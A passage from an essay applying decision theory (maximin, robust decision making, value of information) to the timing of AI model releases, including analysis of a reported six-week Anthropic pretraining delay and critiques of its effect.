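These are strong objections to maximin and to the third form of precaution. They weaken the second form much less, since a regulator who buys insurance already compares the premium with the protection. Farber reports that Sunstein has more recently endorsed maximin for some catastrophic risks, with guardrails. These would have to exclude cases like the heart drug, and it is hard to see how a regulator could write them without some idea of the probabilities.

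### Choices that hold up across many futures

An analyst can often decide with a rough idea of the probability of danger. The next table gives the expected value of each option at four probabilities.

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Wait and test | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 7.9 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.1 | 6.9 | 0 |
| 5% | −40.5 | 2.6 | 0 |
| 10% | −91.0 | −2.8 | 0 |

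If one expert puts the chance at 0.5% and another at 5%, they differ by a factor of ten, but both estimates favor waiting. If they say 2% and 20%, their disagreement affects the decision, and research that might narrow it is worth paying for. For any chance up to 10%, waiting falls short of the best option by less than 3. Never releasing can fall short by 10, and releasing now by 91.

Robust decision making, a method from the research organisation RAND, does this on a much larger scale. Analysts run computer models under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for a plan that does tolerably well under most of them. They then search for the conditions under which the plan fails, change it to cope with those conditions, and run the models again.

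In the release example, the search would soon show that the case for waiting depends on the quality of the tests. If testing prevents only half of the harm instead of nine tenths, waiting yields −500 when the model is dangerous, and it is the best option only when the chance of danger is between about 0.4% and 1.6%. The developer could respond with a pilot for 1% of its customers. If harm is proportional to the number of users, the pilot yields −10 when the model is dangerous. If it also yields 8 when the model is safe, it beats never releasing up to a 44% chance of danger. But the pilot offers little protection if a single user could start an epidemic.

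Analysts have to choose which futures to include, so the method cannot protect a developer from a harm nobody thought of. Success in 95% of the computer runs does not mean that a plan has a 95% chance of success, because the runs are based on assumptions and nobody has shown that they are equally likely.

### When waiting is worth its cost

Waiting did well in these examples because the tests prevented most of the harm. A developer that delays for the same time but learns nothing gets 8 if the model is safe and −1,000 if it is dangerous, so it never does better than it would by releasing at once. Information can be extremely valuable when it arrives in time to change a decision. Farber cites an estimate that knowing early where the climate's tipping points lie could be worth up to 3% of the world's annual output.

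Delay is less useful if the developer can undo a release. If it could withdraw a dangerous model quickly enough to limit the loss to 20, releasing now would beat waiting at any probability. Nordhaus argued similarly that governments could correct course on climate change if warming turned out to be severe. Weitzman replied that this would be sound for pollutants that soon leave the air, but that about 35% of added carbon dioxide remains after a century and 20% after a thousand years. Conte and Kelly found later models in which governments learn fast enough to correct course. The argument works for an AI model kept on the developer's own servers, but not for one whose weights have been published.

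The value of waiting also depends on what rivals do meanwhile. If the chance of danger is 1% and a rival might cause the full harm of 1,000 by releasing a similar model during the delay, waiting is still better than releasing now unless the chance of the rival doing so is above about 78%. So "someone else will do it anyway" is a good argument for releasing now only if it is very likely to be true.

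Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled this kind of regulation in 2024. In their economic model, a new technology raises productivity in many industries but may also cause serious damage, and society learns about the danger over time. The best policy is usually to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because the potential damage is greater.

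Carpenter and colleagues write that the best taxes and regulations in the model depend on certain thresholds of damage, and they ask how policymakers could estimate the damage before it happened. The model therefore supports gradual adoption better than it supports any particular speed of adoption.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling this "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by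 January.

In December the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, estimated that the six-week delay had postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length. Amodei's description and this estimate could both be right, because a company can lose much of its lead while the rest of the industry carries on. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. The AI Futures Project favours a far longer slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

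A delay of two or three days gives the world almost no time to learn anything. In September, Amodei had written that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The delay was less than 1% of that time.

The delay could still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own model, which gets the full six weeks of extra work. With the payoffs from the release table and a 1% chance of danger, a delay that lowers the payoff by 2 is worthwhile if the work prevents about a fifth of the harm. At a 5% chance, preventing about 4% of the harm is enough. The AI Futures Project's estimate of days does not measure this benefit. To judge the delay, an outsider would need to know what the security and alignment work achieved.

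Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders cannot check even the dates, because only Anthropic saw the original schedule and it decides when the work is good enough. It does accept that there was some delay. The company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its October stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic could answer the rest of the complaint by publishing beforehand which attacks its security must withstand and which alignment results would extend the delay. If no result could change the start date, the company would be delaying to gather information it did not intend to use.

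Anthropic also now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. OpenAI's experience gives some support for the longer period, since about two months passed between the first warning sign and the Hugging Face break-in.

Unlike a voluntary delay, a law would bind American rivals, but not Chinese ones. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a single 90-day wait could use up a quarter to a half of it. He therefore also wants tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft. Freedom Bunker quotes another objection from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who thinks the plan depends too heavily on trustworthy regulators. Le Pogam also thinks that rules only the largest companies can afford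 to follow would let those companies shut out competitors.

Other developers might copy Anthropic even if no law required it. Amodei hopes for such a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices help it recruit staff and its competitors then adopt the same practices. Zvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes the others to go faster by competing at the frontier. If several leading companies each delayed by six weeks, dangerous capabilities might be delayed by weeks rather than days.
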